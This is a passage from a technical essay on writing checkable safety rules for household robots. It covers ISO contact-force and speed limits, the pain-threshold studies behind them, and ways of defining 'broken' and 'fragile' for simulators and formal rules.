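The energy at that speed is 1.6 J, about that of a 160-gram apple dropped from a height of one metre. The same arm gets very different limits for other regions:

| Body region | Free to recoil | Trapped, ISO's formula | Trapped, unable to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.15 m/s | 0.15 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| Chest | 0.80 m/s | 0.40 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
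| Lower arm | 1.32 m/s | 0.66 m/s | 0.34 m/s |
| Hand | 1.39 m/s | 0.69 m/s | 0.22 m/s |

The last column uses a correction from Zanella and colleagues, who treat the mass of a trapped hand as infinite because a hand against a counter can't move away. This makes μ equal to the robot's full effective mass. ISO halves the permitted force for a trapped hand but still uses a hand mass of 0.6 kg, as if the hand could move freely. At the 0.69 m/s that ISO's formula permits, the corrected model predicts a peak force of about 450 N on the trapped hand, more than three times the limit. This matters in a kitchen, where people's hands are on or near a hard surface most of the time.

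A robot that cannot tell which part of the body it might hit has to assume it will hit the face. The Franka may then move no faster than 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if it might trap the person, and at the lower speed it takes ten seconds to move one metre. The final draft of ISO 10218-2 also contained a simpler option, which treated any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. Thumm and colleagues object that heavy robots exceed the force limits at that speed. By the formula above, even the light Franka would press on a face with 107 N at 0.25 m/s, which is over the limit of 65 N.

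ISO's estimate of the robot's mass is also crude. The mass that a person feels depends on the arm's pose and the direction of the blow. Zanella and colleagues warn that ISO's figure can be too low in some poses, which makes the speed limit too high to be safe. The estimate also wasn't designed for humanoids. For the 30 kg NEO, it gives a mass of 15 kg and a chest speed limit of 0.54 m/s. If the robot's full mass counts in the collision, as it might when the robot is walking, the limit falls to 0.43 m/s.

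### The volunteers behind the numbers

The limits come partly from earlier German recommendations based on published injury data, and partly from an experiment at the University of Mainz. Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014) describe the experiment in *Kollaborierende Roboter*, their final report to DGUV, the German social accident insurance. They tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metalworkers, at 29 points on the body. According to DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015), the researchers held the body part still and pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against it with steadily increasing force. The volunteer pushed a button when the pressure began to hurt.

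Pain thresholds varied widely between people. At the chewing muscle, the median was 15 N, and the middle 80% of volunteers ranged from 9 to 26 N. At the tip of the index finger, the median was 58 N and the range was 35 to 102 N. Men and metalworkers tolerated more force, while age made little difference among the volunteers. The researchers found only 16 small bruises after 12,047 measurements and concluded that pain thresholds are a safe limit for clamping forces on healthy people.

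The median pain threshold at the chewing muscle is less than a quarter of the 65 N that ISO allows on the face. The test used a small plunger, and the pressure limit is meant to cover such small contact areas. A robot that checks only force could therefore hurt someone by poking their cheek with a fingertip and still stay within the force limit.

Pain is a convenient limit because researchers can measure it in living volunteers. Data on injury come mostly from corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which show little about bruises. Pain usually starts before injury, so a limit based on pain is cautious, but it also makes the robot move slowly. For some collision risks, DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* instead sets the limit at the onset of injury, meaning swelling or a minor bruise.

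Later experiments used impacts instead of a slow plunger. In a follow-up project for DGUV, the Fraunhofer IFF research institute swung a pendulum at volunteers with increasing energy until they felt slight pain. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports a similar trial with 37 people. Its analysis used the 75th percentile of the thresholds, a level at which three in four volunteers already feel pain, and the results differed considerably from those of other studies. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* adds that thresholds vary substantially even within small areas of skin, so a limit is certain only for the exact points tested.

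### Children and frail people

The Mainz study included no one younger than 18, and several later studies tested only men. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 Korean men, and Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, tested 40 men. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* reports tests on 11 people, all men because the funder asked the researchers to exclude differences between the sexes. The researchers also turned away applicants with clotting disorders, although a home robot has to be most careful with people who bruise easily. The Mainz researchers warned that their results do not readily transfer to sick people.

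The body masses have a similar origin. They start from the anatomy of an average man, and the specification's bibliography lists a 1988 report on male military aviators.

Entering a child's weight in the formula without changing the other values makes the rule less protective. If 12 kg, for a toddler, replaces the 40 kg in the chest example, μ falls and the permitted speed rises from 0.80 to 0.91 m/s, because a lighter body is easier to push away. Protecting the child depends on using child-specific values of F and k, but none have been published. Height also matters, because an arm that would touch an adult's abdomen may be level with a toddler's face, where the limit is only 0.15 m/s even for adults.

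The standards do not fill the gap. ISO restricts TS 15066 to industrial robots, though it says the principles may be useful elsewhere. ISO 10218-2:2025 excludes consumer products, the lifting of people, and any place open to the public or to adults who do not work there. ISO 13482, the standard for home robots, has no table of its own. A draft ISO report on contact with machinery in general, *Safety of machinery* (2025), covers the body only up to the shoulders, and ISO referred it back to committee in February 2026.

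When a robot helps someone out of a chair, the contact is deliberate and lasts many seconds. Zanella and colleagues note that the standards contain little about such contact, which can strain joints and muscles without any collision. A robot could pull a frail person up by the wrist with less than the permitted 160 N and still hurt their shoulder.

### Sharp and hot objects

The limits above are for a blunt robot. Thumm and colleagues collected energy limits for sharper shapes from studies of skin damage. A robot that traps a hand may have up to 0.49 J of kinetic energy if its surface is blunt, but only 0.02 J if it has an edge. For an arm with an effective mass of 4.3 kg, this lowers the permitted speed from about 0.5 to 0.1 m/s. The limits for sharp shapes are based on the assumption that human skin resembles the skin of dew claws, the small upper toes of some animals. *Energy-Based Injury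 Protection Database* (2026) uses pig tissue to set thresholds for shearing contact on hands and fingers.

The table mixes limits for pain with limits for skin damage. When the hand is free to recoil, the limit is 0.5 J for a blunt surface and 2.0 J for a wedge. The wedge limit is higher because it marks damage to the skin, whereas the blunt limit marks the onset of pain.

Heat does not appear in the formula at all. A mug of fresh coffee can touch someone's arm with 5 N and burn it. ISO 10218-2 leaves out hazardous loads such as molten metal, and a pan of boiling pasta is a household equivalent. The simplest remedy is to go back to a distance rule for the dangerous part of the object:

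always ( Holding(robot, knife) implies distance(blade, person) > 0 )

The robot can then still offer the handle, though a person may reach for the blade.

### Controllers that bound contact energy

The arm controllers of the previous section stop whenever the space the arm might sweep overlaps the space the person might reach. Thumm and colleagues relax this condition in a controller they call SARA shield, which permits contact if the arm would carry little enough energy. It keeps the same cycle of short movements with a stop in reserve, and adds two steps wherever the arm and the person might meet:

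1. It checks whether the arm could trap the body part. It rules this out if, for example, the gap between the arm and the table is wider than the body part, or if the arm is moving away from the table.
2. It compares the arm's kinetic energy with the limit for that body part, type of contact and shape of the arm's surface. If the energy is too high, the arm carries out the stop in reserve.

The team tested the energy bound on a Schunk arm. For trapped contact, the arm pressed on a measuring device that imitated five body regions, using four tool shapes and five trials of each combination. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. For free contact, the arm struck a pendulum 150 times, using five energy limits and six pendulum weights, and the pendulum's swing never showed more energy than allowed. The trials involved no people, so they did not test whether staying within these limits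 prevents pain.

SARA shield let the arm work much faster than the more restrictive controllers did. The researchers recorded six people doing assembly and stacking tasks beside the stationary arm, then replayed their movements in simulation. With SARA shield, the arm completed 92.6% of the path that an unrestricted arm would have covered, compared with 59.2% for the controller that avoids all contact and 6.8% for a fixed stopping zone. With a person beside the moving arm, SARA shield completed 93.7% and the controller that avoids all contact completed 55.9%.

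The proof depends on several assumptions that are easier to satisfy in a laboratory than at home. The controller needs the person's position within a known error, which the team obtained from a motion-tracking system. It also needs a map of everything that could trap a body part, which goes out of date when someone moves a chair. Finally, the proof assumes that people do not move into a painful contact. In the speed formula, v is the speed at which the person and the robot approach each other, so a person who walks into a motionless arm at 1.6 m/s exceeds the chest limit.

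Thumm and colleagues limit the energy of contact with the face to 0.11 J, a value from ISO's energy table that should be checked before reuse. Under the spring model, this energy corresponds to a force of 128 N, about twice ISO's force limit for the face. That 65 N limit would allow only 0.03 J. Two robots, one using the energy limit and the other the force limit, could each have a valid proof of compliance and differ by a factor of four in the energy they may deliver to a face.

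In *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023) instead have the controller track a virtual store of energy and draw on it whenever the motors add energy to the arm. If the store starts below the limit for the body region, the arm cannot build up more energy than that limit. A finite store of any size proves that the robot is *passive*, meaning that it cannot generate unlimited energy. Zanella and colleagues warn that engineers sometimes take this as proof of safety, although a passive robot with a large store can still hit hard.

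### Blows and falls from humanoids

There is much less evidence on humanoids than on robot arms. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded accidents between people and humanoids into twelve types. The robot fell onto a person in 18 accidents, struck someone with its arm or torso in 15, and crushed or pinched someone during a handover in 12. These counts are not rates per hour of use.

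In a lawsuit reported by Futurism, Gruendel, a former engineer at Figure, alleges that impact tests on the company's Figure 02 robot measured forces twenty times above the pain threshold, and estimates that they were more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. According to Notebookcheck, a Figure spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit the claims in court.

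In June 2026, a remotely controlled humanoid robot, apparently a Unitree G1, kicked a child in the stomach during a show in Xinjiang, Futurism reports in *Robot in Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Small Child*. The child was not seriously injured. Earlier that year, a G1 fell over in front of a crowd, thrashed its limbs and bloodied a man's nose.

A speed limit on planned movements could have prevented the kick, but not the fall. A body that drops half a metre lands at about 3.1 m/s, nearly six times the 0.54 m/s worked out above for NEO and a person's chest. Padding may help. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes falls of the PM01 humanoid with and without a soft protective layer. The layer cut the area of the robot's surface exposed to pressures above 10 megapascals from 674.8 to 142.6 cm². That threshold is about five times the median pressure at which the Mainz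 volunteers' fingertips began to hurt, and the pressures arose between the robot and the ground. The tests therefore show that the padding protects the robot, but do not establish how much it would protect a person underneath.

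## Defining a broken object by its state and purpose

The force and pressure limits give Hits a definition that a robot can check, at least for healthy adults. The second kitchen rule still contains a word without a definition:

for every object x in the kitchen: always not **Broken**(x)

Six cases are useful for testing any definition of Broken:

- The robot chips the rim of a cup, which still holds coffee.
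- The robot drops a phone. The screen cracks, but the phone works.
- The robot cracks an egg into a pan because the owner asked for a fried egg.
- The robot slices a loaf of bread on request.
- The robot's elbow brushes a child's card house, which collapses. No card has a mark on it.
- The robot leaves alone a vase that already had a crack this morning.

Most owners would blame the robot for the cup, the phone and the card house, but not for the egg, the bread or the vase.

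### Breakage flags in simulators

"Broken" is easiest to define in a simulator, because the simulator can store it as data. AI2-THOR, a set of simulated household rooms from the Allen Institute for AI, gives objects two fields: breakable records whether the object can break, and isBroken records whether it has. An object breaks when a program calls the action BreakObject, or when it hits something with more force than its threshold allows. It then stays broken until someone resets the scene, according to AI2-THOR's *Object State Changes*.

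The flag covers different kinds of damage. When a glass vase breaks, it shatters into fragments that no longer count as objects, so the robot cannot pick them up and a formula cannot refer to them. When a laptop breaks, its screen cracks, and the robot can still open, close and carry it but can never switch it on again. *Grounding Language Models with Semantic Digital Twins for Robotic Planning* (2025) reproduces the same rule for phones. This simulator therefore can't represent a phone that still works with a cracked screen. It can't represent a chipped cup either, because a cup is either whole or in fragments.

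Slicing a loaf of bread sets a field called isSliced and replaces the loaf with slices, but does not change isBroken. An egg is both sliceable and breakable, and slicing it may just break it. The isBroken flag is the same whether the egg went into the pan or onto the floor, so a rule against isBroken would also forbid cracking an egg to fry it.

Some kinds of damage are missing altogether. If the robot tips a glass of water over the laptop, the water vanishes instead of forming a puddle, and the documentation describes no way for the water to harm the laptop.

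OmniGibson, a household simulator from Stanford University, once had a Broken predicate too. It became true when a contact force exceeded a threshold that developers could set for each kind of object. The current documentation doesn't describe one. BEHAVIOR's *Object States* gives the number of states as 34, and those it describes include Burnt, Frozen, OnFire and Folded. BEHAVIOR's *Transition Rules* covers changes that the physics engine can't compute, such as slicing. When an active blade touches an apple, the simulator deletes the apple and puts two halves in its place. There is no such rule for breaking. The closest equivalent to a ruined object is "sludge", the substance a blender produces when its contents match no recipe.

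OmniGibson does contain broken glass, as a kind of object. BEHAVIOR's *broken__glass.n.01* files it under containers and marks it as breakable. A household chore uses it: BEHAVIOR's *clean_up_broken_glass-0* begins with three pieces on the dining-room floor and ends when this formula is true:

for every piece of broken glass g: Inside(g, bin)

A program can check this without a definition of Broken because the formula refers only to positions. The glass was never intact during this task, so the program does not need to determine when it broke.

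Deleting objects also creates a loophole in the kitchen rule, which covers every object in the kitchen. If the simulator deletes a vase when it shatters, Broken can no longer be true of the vase, so the rule still holds. The rule should instead cover every object that was there at the start and count deleted objects as broken.

On a physical robot, no program sets a flag when an object breaks. *REFLECT* (2023), a system that summarises a robot's experience to explain its failures, lists the states each object can be in. In simulation, an egg can be cracked and a mug can be broken. In the real-world experiments, the only states listed for the mug are filled with coffee and empty.

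### Shape, function and value

A definition that works outside a simulator could make Broken(x) true if x has lost a part or permanently changed shape. A robot could check this by comparing a new scan of the object with an old one. This definition correctly classifies the cup and the phone, and the card house if it counts as an object. It wrongly counts the egg and the bread as broken, even though the owner wants their shape changed. It also misses a phone that fell into the sink and looks undamaged but no longer turns on.

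A phone ruined by water suggests a definition by function, in which Broken(x) is true if x can no longer do what it is for. Under this definition, slicing a loaf of bread does not break it, because the loaf is for eating and slicing helps. *ManiPhysicsBench* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robots that grip delicate objects, uses a version of this idea, counting damage as irreversible harm that compromises the object's intended use. It leaves out towels because squashing a towel in an ordinary grip does not make it less useful.

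Defining breakage as loss of function misses a chipped cup or a cracked phone that still works. An engineer could list more functions for each object. If a cup must also be safe to drink from, a sharp chip on the rim counts as breakage. But every hard case then depends on the list, which varies by household. For example, a mug used to hold pencils still works without its handle. A card house has no function beyond standing, and its collapse is reversible in the sense that a child could build it again.

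The owner minds a loss of value, so Broken(x) could mean that x is now worth less to its owner. The table compares the four definitions. The simulator flag column follows AI2-THOR.

| Case | Simulator flag | Lost shape or parts | Lost function | Lost value to owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipped cup | No such state | Broken | Not broken | Broken |
| Cracked phone that works | No such state | Broken | Not broken | Broken |
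| Egg cracked into the pan | Broken | Broken | Not broken | Not broken |
| Bread sliced on request | Not broken | Broken | Not broken | Not broken |
| Toppled card house | Not broken | Broken | Unclear | Broken |
| Vase with an old crack | No such state | Broken | Depends on whether it leaks | Not broken |

Only the last column agrees with the owners in all six cases, but no sensor can measure it. The definition also has counterexamples. A newspaper loses value after a day without being broken. An owner who hasn't noticed the chip values the cup as much as before, so a robot could keep the cup from counting as broken by turning the chipped side to the wall. Two people who share a kitchen may disagree about what the cup is worth.

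Because of its old crack, the vase violates the rule from the start. Exempting objects that were broken at the start solves this, but then the robot may smash the cracked vase to pieces. A yes-or-no predicate can't express that a broken thing got worse. A scale can:

- level 0: intact
- level 1: surface damage, such as a chip or a scratch
- level 2: a crack or a missing part
- level 3: in pieces

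The rule can then forbid the robot from raising an object's damage level, whatever it was at the start. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) uses a much finer scale, on which an object's health falls from 100 to 0 as force, heat and liquid harm it. Another approach avoids the word "broken" and penalises any change that nobody asked for.

### What "fragile" adds

A robot should handle the vase gently while it is still whole, so rules about care have to refer to a property of intact objects, most obviously Fragile(x). An ontology, a structured list of kinds of things and their properties, can supply this property. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) builds one called ManipVerse so that its temporal rules can apply to many objects without a separate version for each.

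ManipVerse covers 262 entities, of which 220 are categories of objects and 42 are classes of fixtures such as appliances. It has 60 properties, including "fragile" and "microwavable", and 1,569 links between entities and properties, or about six per entity. Each entity has a place in four separate hierarchies, which record what it is, what hazards it carries, what one can do with it and what role it plays in a task. The properties come from three sources:

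1. Some come directly from the simulator's own data.
2. Fixed rules derive others, for example that uncooked meat is raw.
3. A language model suggests the rest, and the researchers check its suggestions against real settings.

Rules based on properties scale well because a rule about fragile things applies to a new object as soon as someone tags its category as fragile. Rules can also combine properties, such as one that prohibits running a heating appliance with something uncookable inside.

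The tag is coarse, however, because it applies to a whole category, and objects in the same category can differ. In AI2-THOR, a bowl may be plastic, glass or ceramic, and only some bowls can break. The tag also doesn't allow for degrees. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that on a physical robot, a recognition system would first have to identify the object correctly, and that such systems are noisy and can fail.

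Tagging an object "fragile" doesn't define what the word means. Under *BreakabilityProperty*, SUMO, a large general-purpose ontology, describes a fragile object as "very breakable" and an unbreakable one as an object that can't be broken "under ordinary circumstances". Neither entry quantifies "very" or lists the ordinary circumstances.

Philosophers have tried to do better. Fragility is their standard example of a disposition, a property that concerns how a thing would behave. The simplest analysis is that an object is fragile if it would break if struck. The word "would" is essential. With the ordinary logical "implies", the formula

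Struck(x) implies Broken(x)

is true of anything that nobody strikes, so a brick in a cupboard would be fragile. The analysis needs a counterfactual conditional, which concerns what would happen if x were struck, even if nobody ever strikes it.

C. B. Martin showed in 1994 that the counterfactual version fails too. He described a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes the wire live the moment a conductor touches it. The wire is dead, yet current would flow if a conductor touched it. Philosophers call such cases *finks*. In David Lewis's 1997 version, a sorcerer would make a fragile glass unbreakable the instant anyone struck it, so the glass is fragile but would not break if struck. Lewis repaired the analysis so that, roughly, the glass is fragile if striking it would break it provided that it kept its present internal structure.

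A glass in packing foam is a counterexample to the repaired version. When someone strikes it, its structure does not change and it does not break, but people would still call it fragile. Philosophers say that the foam *masks* the fragility. Alexander Bird made this kind of objection to Lewis in 1998, using the example of a poison whose antidote stops it from killing.

In 2008, David Manley and Ryan Wasserman raised further problems with defining "fragile" as "would break if struck". A sturdy concrete block with one weak corner is not fragile, even though it might break if it landed on that corner at exactly the wrong angle. Fragility also comes in degrees, since a wine glass is more fragile than a tumbler, while "would break if struck" is either true or false. They proposed that an object has a disposition such as fragility if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases.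 For fragility, the relevant cases are strikes and drops with different forces, angles and surfaces.

Defining an object as fragile if it breaks in more than a set proportion of test drops comes closest to something a program could check. Suppose an engineer simulates 100 drops of each object onto a tiled floor from various heights up to a metre, and a wine glass breaks in 85 of them, a thick tumbler in 30 and an enamel mug in none. With a threshold of 50%, only the wine glass is fragile, but with a threshold of 20%, the tumbler is too. On carpet, the glass and tumbler would break less often, and perhaps nothing in the room would count as fragile. In ordinary speech, context determines the suitable proportion, but for a program, someone has to choose the test drops and the threshold.

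The packed glass also shows that a robot should use two predicates:

- Fragile(x) is a lasting property of the object. It stays true while the glass is in its foam.
- WouldBreak(x, u) is true if command u, carried out now, would break x. It is false for most commands while the foam is in place, and becomes true for many of them once the robot unwraps the glass.

A safety filter should use WouldBreak, because the filter checks a particular command in particular circumstances. The simple conditional is therefore the right form for the check, although it fails as an account of the word "fragile". The Fragile tag is still a useful default when the world model cannot predict a command's effect. A robot that had only the tag would be needlessly careful with the packed glass, and too rough with a cracked jar if nobody had tagged jars as fragile.

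Both predicates depend on Broken. If Broken includes chips, more of the 100 drops count as breaking the tumbler, so it may be classified as fragile even though the glass is the same.

### The egg-cracking problem

Researchers in logical artificial intelligence have tried to write down what a cook knows when breaking an egg on purpose. The computer scientist Ernest Davis posed the problem in the 1990s. A cook knocks a raw egg against the edge of a glass bowl, pulls the two halves of the shell apart over the bowl, and lets the contents drop in. The axioms, formulas that the reasoner takes as true, should imply that the yolk ends up whole in the bowl and the shell in the cook's hands. They should also cover variants in which the cook strikes too fast or too slowly, the bowl is upside down or made of paper, or the egg is hard-boiled or replaced by a coconut.

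Vladimir Lifschitz, Leora Morgenstern and Murray Shanahan each published a set of axioms between 1998 and 2004. Morgenstern called hers mid-sized because it was much larger than the toy problems common in the field and much smaller than projects to encode all of common sense. Shanahan used the event calculus, a logic for stating which events start and end which conditions.

A few seconds of cooking require several kinds of knowledge:

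- **Containment.** The shell holds the white and the yolk until it has a large enough opening. The bowl holds things only if it is upright and bigger than they are.
- **Impact.** A knock of the right strength cracks the shell without crushing it.
- **Falling.** Liquid that leaves the shell lands on whatever is directly below.
- **Persistence.** Whatever no event affects stays as it was. The bowl does not move, and the yolk remains whole unless something pierces it.

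The central rule about impact might look like this, where f is the force of the knock and a and b are two thresholds:

- f < a implies the shell stays whole
- a ≤ f < b implies the shell cracks
- f ≥ b implies the egg is crushed

A single predicate Broken would not be enough to specify how a robot should crack an egg into a bowl. If the robot succeeds, the shell is in two pieces, the yolk is intact and the bowl has no crack. A rule that permits breaking an egg therefore has to refer to the egg's parts and to the things it touches.

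The axioms mainly cover the successful case and handle only some of the variants. Each new variant requires more facts, such as how paper bends or how hard a coconut is. The thresholds a and b differ from egg to egg and cannot be derived from logic. The axioms also leave open Shanahan's question of how a robot's interaction with the world could ground the symbols in his formulas. They take the cook's purpose as given, and Davis's problem covers what happens to the egg but not how a robot would know that this is the egg to crack.

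### A rule that permits intended breaking

Suppose the owner in the kitchen asks for a fried egg along with the glass of water. The damage scale makes it possible to write a rule that allows this and still protects the vase:

for every object x that was in the kitchen at the start:
always ( RobotWorsens(x) implies ( level(x) ≤ allowed(x) and InPlace(x) ) )

RobotWorsens(x) is true at any step where the robot causes level(x) to rise. The number allowed(x) is the highest level of damage that the owner's request permits for x. InPlace(x) is true while x is where the request calls for breaking it. Shell and yolk count as separate objects, and the values for the fried egg are:

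| Object | allowed(x) | InPlace(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Shell of the chosen egg | 3 | Over the pan |
| Yolk of the chosen egg | 0 | Nowhere |
| Every other egg | 0 | Nowhere |
| Glass, pan, vase | 0 | Nowhere |

If the robot cracks the egg over the pan, the shell goes from level 0 to level 3, which is allowed there. If it drops the egg on the floor, the shell also reaches level 3, but this breaks the rule because it happens in the wrong place. For scrambled eggs, allowed(yolk) would be 3. The robot has to choose an egg before it starts, because the owner asked for "an egg" without specifying which one. Otherwise, it could crack all six and count each as the requested egg.

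The rule matches the owners' answers in the six test cases if someone fills in the values correctly. The cup rises to level 1 and the phone to level 2, both above their allowed level of 0. The loaf may reach level 3 on the chopping board. The vase is at level 2 all day, so the robot violates the rule only if it makes the vase worse. The card house needs its own entry, because a list of only the cards would show no damage.

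Engineers can make most of the terms precise, though not easily. They can define level(x) for common materials and estimate it from images or forces. To define RobotWorsens, they must use one of the formal theories of causation. They can define InPlace with coordinates once someone has chosen the place.

The term allowed(x) remains undefined. It depends on what the owner meant, which the request rarely spells out. Someone who asks for a fried egg does not mention breaking the shell. If allowed(x) is 0 for everything the owner does not mention, the robot must ask permission to tear open a packet of pasta, squeeze a lemon or break the seal on a jar. If it is 3 for every food, the robot may slice the birthday cake before the party. A language model could estimate allowed(x) from the request and the scene, but the formula would be only as reliable as the estimate. If the owner asks the robot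 to clear the table while the card house is standing on it, allowed(card house) could be 0 or 3, depending on whether the child has finished playing with it.

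## Measuring damage by force, heat and liquid

To enforce the rule for the fried egg, a safety filter has to predict whether a command would raise an object's damage level. A picture of an intact vase does not contain that information, so the filter has to start from quantities a robot can calculate, such as speed, force and temperature. It also needs a damage threshold for each object, which is the load, temperature or exposure above which the object counts as harmed.

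Packaging engineers have worked with such thresholds for decades, because they have to decide how much foam a product needs to survive shipping.

### The damage boundary

A shock has a size, the total change in speed ΔV, and an abruptness, the peak acceleration A. ASTM's *Standard Test Methods for Mechanical-Shock Fragility of Products, Using Shock Machines* (1999), a document from an American standards organisation, defines a limit for each:

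- The *critical velocity change*, Vc. A shock with a smaller ΔV does no damage, however abrupt it is.
- The *critical acceleration*, Ac. A shock with a lower peak does no damage, however much speed it takes away.

Damage therefore requires a shock that exceeds both limits:

Damaged(x) if ΔV > Vc(x) and A > Ac(x)

On a graph of peak acceleration against velocity change, the line around the harmful region is the *damage boundary*.

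To find Vc, an engineer fixes the product to a platform that falls and receives a shock lasting at most 3 milliseconds. The first shock should be harmless. The engineer inspects the product, raises the velocity change by perhaps 0.13 m/s and repeats until something fails. Vc is the midpoint between the velocity changes of the last shock the product survived and the one that damaged it. To find Ac, the engineer runs a similar series with longer shocks, each of nearly constant acceleration, and raises the acceleration by perhaps 5 g (five times the acceleration of gravity) each time.

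The longer shocks must change the speed by at least 1.57 times Vc. That factor is π/2, which comes from treating the product's weakest part as a weight on a spring. Let ω be 2π times the spring's natural frequency, and let the part fail when its acceleration reaches a. A sudden jolt accelerates the part by up to ωΔV, so Vc = a/ω. Under a constant acceleration A, the part overshoots and its acceleration reaches 2A after half a swing, so Ac = a/2. Half a swing takes π/ω seconds, and a shock at Ac must last at least that long for the load to peak. In that time it changes the speed by (a/2)(π/ω), which is 1.57 Vc.

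In this test, "damage" means that a product stops working or that its appearance changes unacceptably, so the engineer must first decide what counts as damage. Both limits also depend on the direction of impact, so a wine glass would need separate values for landing on its base and on its rim.

### Dropping a mug

An object that falls from height h hits the floor at a speed of √(2gh), which is about 2 m/s from 0.2 m and 4 m/s from 0.8 m. If the floor stops it at a steady rate over a distance s, the deceleration is h/s times g.

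Suppose tests on a mug had given Vc = 3 m/s and Ac = 100 g. If it doesn't bounce, the boundary gives these results:

| Drop | Stopping distance | Velocity change | Deceleration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m onto tile | 1 mm | 2 m/s | 200 g | Survives |
| 0.8 m onto tile | 1 mm | 4 m/s | 800 g | Damaged |
| 0.8 m onto a foam mat | 2 cm | 4 m/s | 40 g | Survives |

The short fall is harmless because the mug lands too slowly, and the fall onto the mat is harmless because the mat stops the mug gently enough. A bounce makes damage more likely, because ΔV includes the speed at which the mug leaves the floor. If the mug rebounds at 30% of its landing speed, the greatest harmless drop onto tile decreases from 0.46 m to 0.27 m.

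A robot could use this as a rule about carrying, where clearance is the height above whatever lies underneath:

always ( Holding(robot, mug) implies clearance(mug) < 0.27 m )

A failed grip would then be harmless, but the robot would have to carry the mug at shin height and could not take it off a kitchen counter. The threshold is also uncertain. In a trial with three types of packaged item, ASTM reports standard deviations between repeated tests of 0.17, 0.37 and 0.55 m/s. If the mug's threshold had the largest of these deviations, a mug one standard deviation weaker than average would survive a bouncing fall of only 0.18 m.

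A manufacturer can break a few phones to learn what the rest can withstand, but this method doesn't work for an owner's only vase. The boundary also covers only shocks, whereas a robot can damage things by squeezing, heating or wetting them.

### Damage as lost health

Force, heat and liquid all lower an object's health on OopsieVerse's 100-point scale. Balaji and colleagues built OopsieVerse, which has 32 tasks, as an add-on to the household simulators OmniGibson and RoboCasa. The robot has a health score too. The program calculates damage separately for each rigid part and gives the object the health of its worst part, so a table with one snapped leg counts as ruined.

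For mechanical damage, the program takes each contact force on a part and splits it into a component along the part's acceleration and a component across it. It adds up the sizes of the components to get F∥ and F⊥. The first is large in knocks and landings, which change an object's motion. The second is large when something presses on an object without moving it. Because the program adds sizes and ignores signs, two fingers squeezing from opposite sides don't cancel out. The load and the damage are then

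ε = αF∥ + βF⊥

damage per step = Λ · max(ε − threshold, 0)

The weights α and β set how sensitive the object is to knocks and to pressure, and Λ sets how quickly it loses health above the threshold.

One of the tasks is to put a box of cereal on a shelf that also holds a wine glass. The glass has α = 1, β = 0.5, a threshold of 15 N and Λ = 100. Say the box knocks the glass sideways with 14.5 N while the shelf holds it up with 2 N, and ignore friction. Then

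ε = 1 × 14.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 15.5 N

damage = 100 × (15.5 − 15) = 50

The glass loses half its health in a single simulation step. At 14 N it would have lost none, and at 15 N it would have lost all of it. For brittle objects, the scale from 100 to 0 therefore works almost like a yes-or-no flag. Many of the tests count an outcome as safe if every object's health stays above 95, which for this glass means the force must stay less than 0.05 N above 14 N.

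The heat and liquid formulas both subtract health in proportion to the excess beyond a limit. For heat, an object loses Λ health points per step for each degree outside its tolerated temperature range. The robot's upper limit is 40 °C with Λ = 1, so at 50 °C its health is gone after ten steps. For liquid, the program counts the simulated water particles touching a part. A laptop tolerates 20 and loses 5 points per step for each further particle. This improves on AI2-THOR, where spilled water vanishes, but a simulator with smaller particles would count more of them in the same puddle. Only OmniGibson tracks temperature and liquids, so these formulas do not run in RoboCasa.

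The heat formula doesn't cover a common way that glass breaks. Boiling water can crack a cold vase because one side of the glass expands before the other, but the formula uses a single temperature for the whole object and doesn't include how fast that temperature changes.

### The length of a simulation step

A simulator advances time in small steps, and the formulas subtract damage at every step. As printed, none of the formulas accounts for the length of a step, so the result depends on the step length used.

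OopsieVerse's default object has α = β = 1, a threshold of 30 N and Λ = 0.1, so it loses 1 point per step when pushed with 40 N. A one-second push removes 60 points in a simulator that runs 60 steps a second, but 120 points at 120 steps a second, which is enough to destroy the object.

For short knocks, the simulator's time step can change the calculated force itself. If a 0.2 kg wine glass changes speed by 0.1 m/s and the simulator resolves the knock in one step, the average force is 1.2 N for a step of 1/60 s and 20 N for a step of 1/1,000 s. Only the 20 N force destroys the glass. The real force depends on how stiff the glass and the box are.

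Any set of parameters therefore holds only for the step length it was tuned for. For sustained loads, heat and liquid, this is easy to fix by expressing Λ as a loss per second and multiplying it by the step length. For knocks, it would be better to use the change in speed, as packaging engineers do, because it hardly depends on the step length.

### Setting the thresholds by hand

The researchers chose the parameters for each object themselves. The six objects below all have α = 1 and β = 0.5. The last column shows the load that takes each object from full health to zero in one step.

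| Object | Threshold (N) | Λ | Destroyed in one step at (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine glass | 15 | 100 | 16 |
| Beer bottle | 15 | 100 | 16 |
| Vase | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Water glass | 50 | 100 | 51 |
| Plate | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Coffee cup | 150 | 1 | 250 |

A beer bottle is less delicate than a wine glass. Balaji and colleagues present their threshold values, which users can edit and tune, as a workable stand-in for real physics, and they suggest that language models could automate the work. Park and colleagues object that thresholds set this way aren't based on an object's material, and that the method ignores where on the object the robot presses.

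The list of damageable objects matters as much as the thresholds. In the task "ignite wood", only the robot can lose health. GR00T, a VLA from the chip maker NVIDIA, completed 60% of its runs, none of them safely, because the robot got too hot. Sparks landing on the rug would not have counted as damage. The countertop-wiping task also tracks only the robot, which can damage itself by pressing too hard.

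### What the robots did

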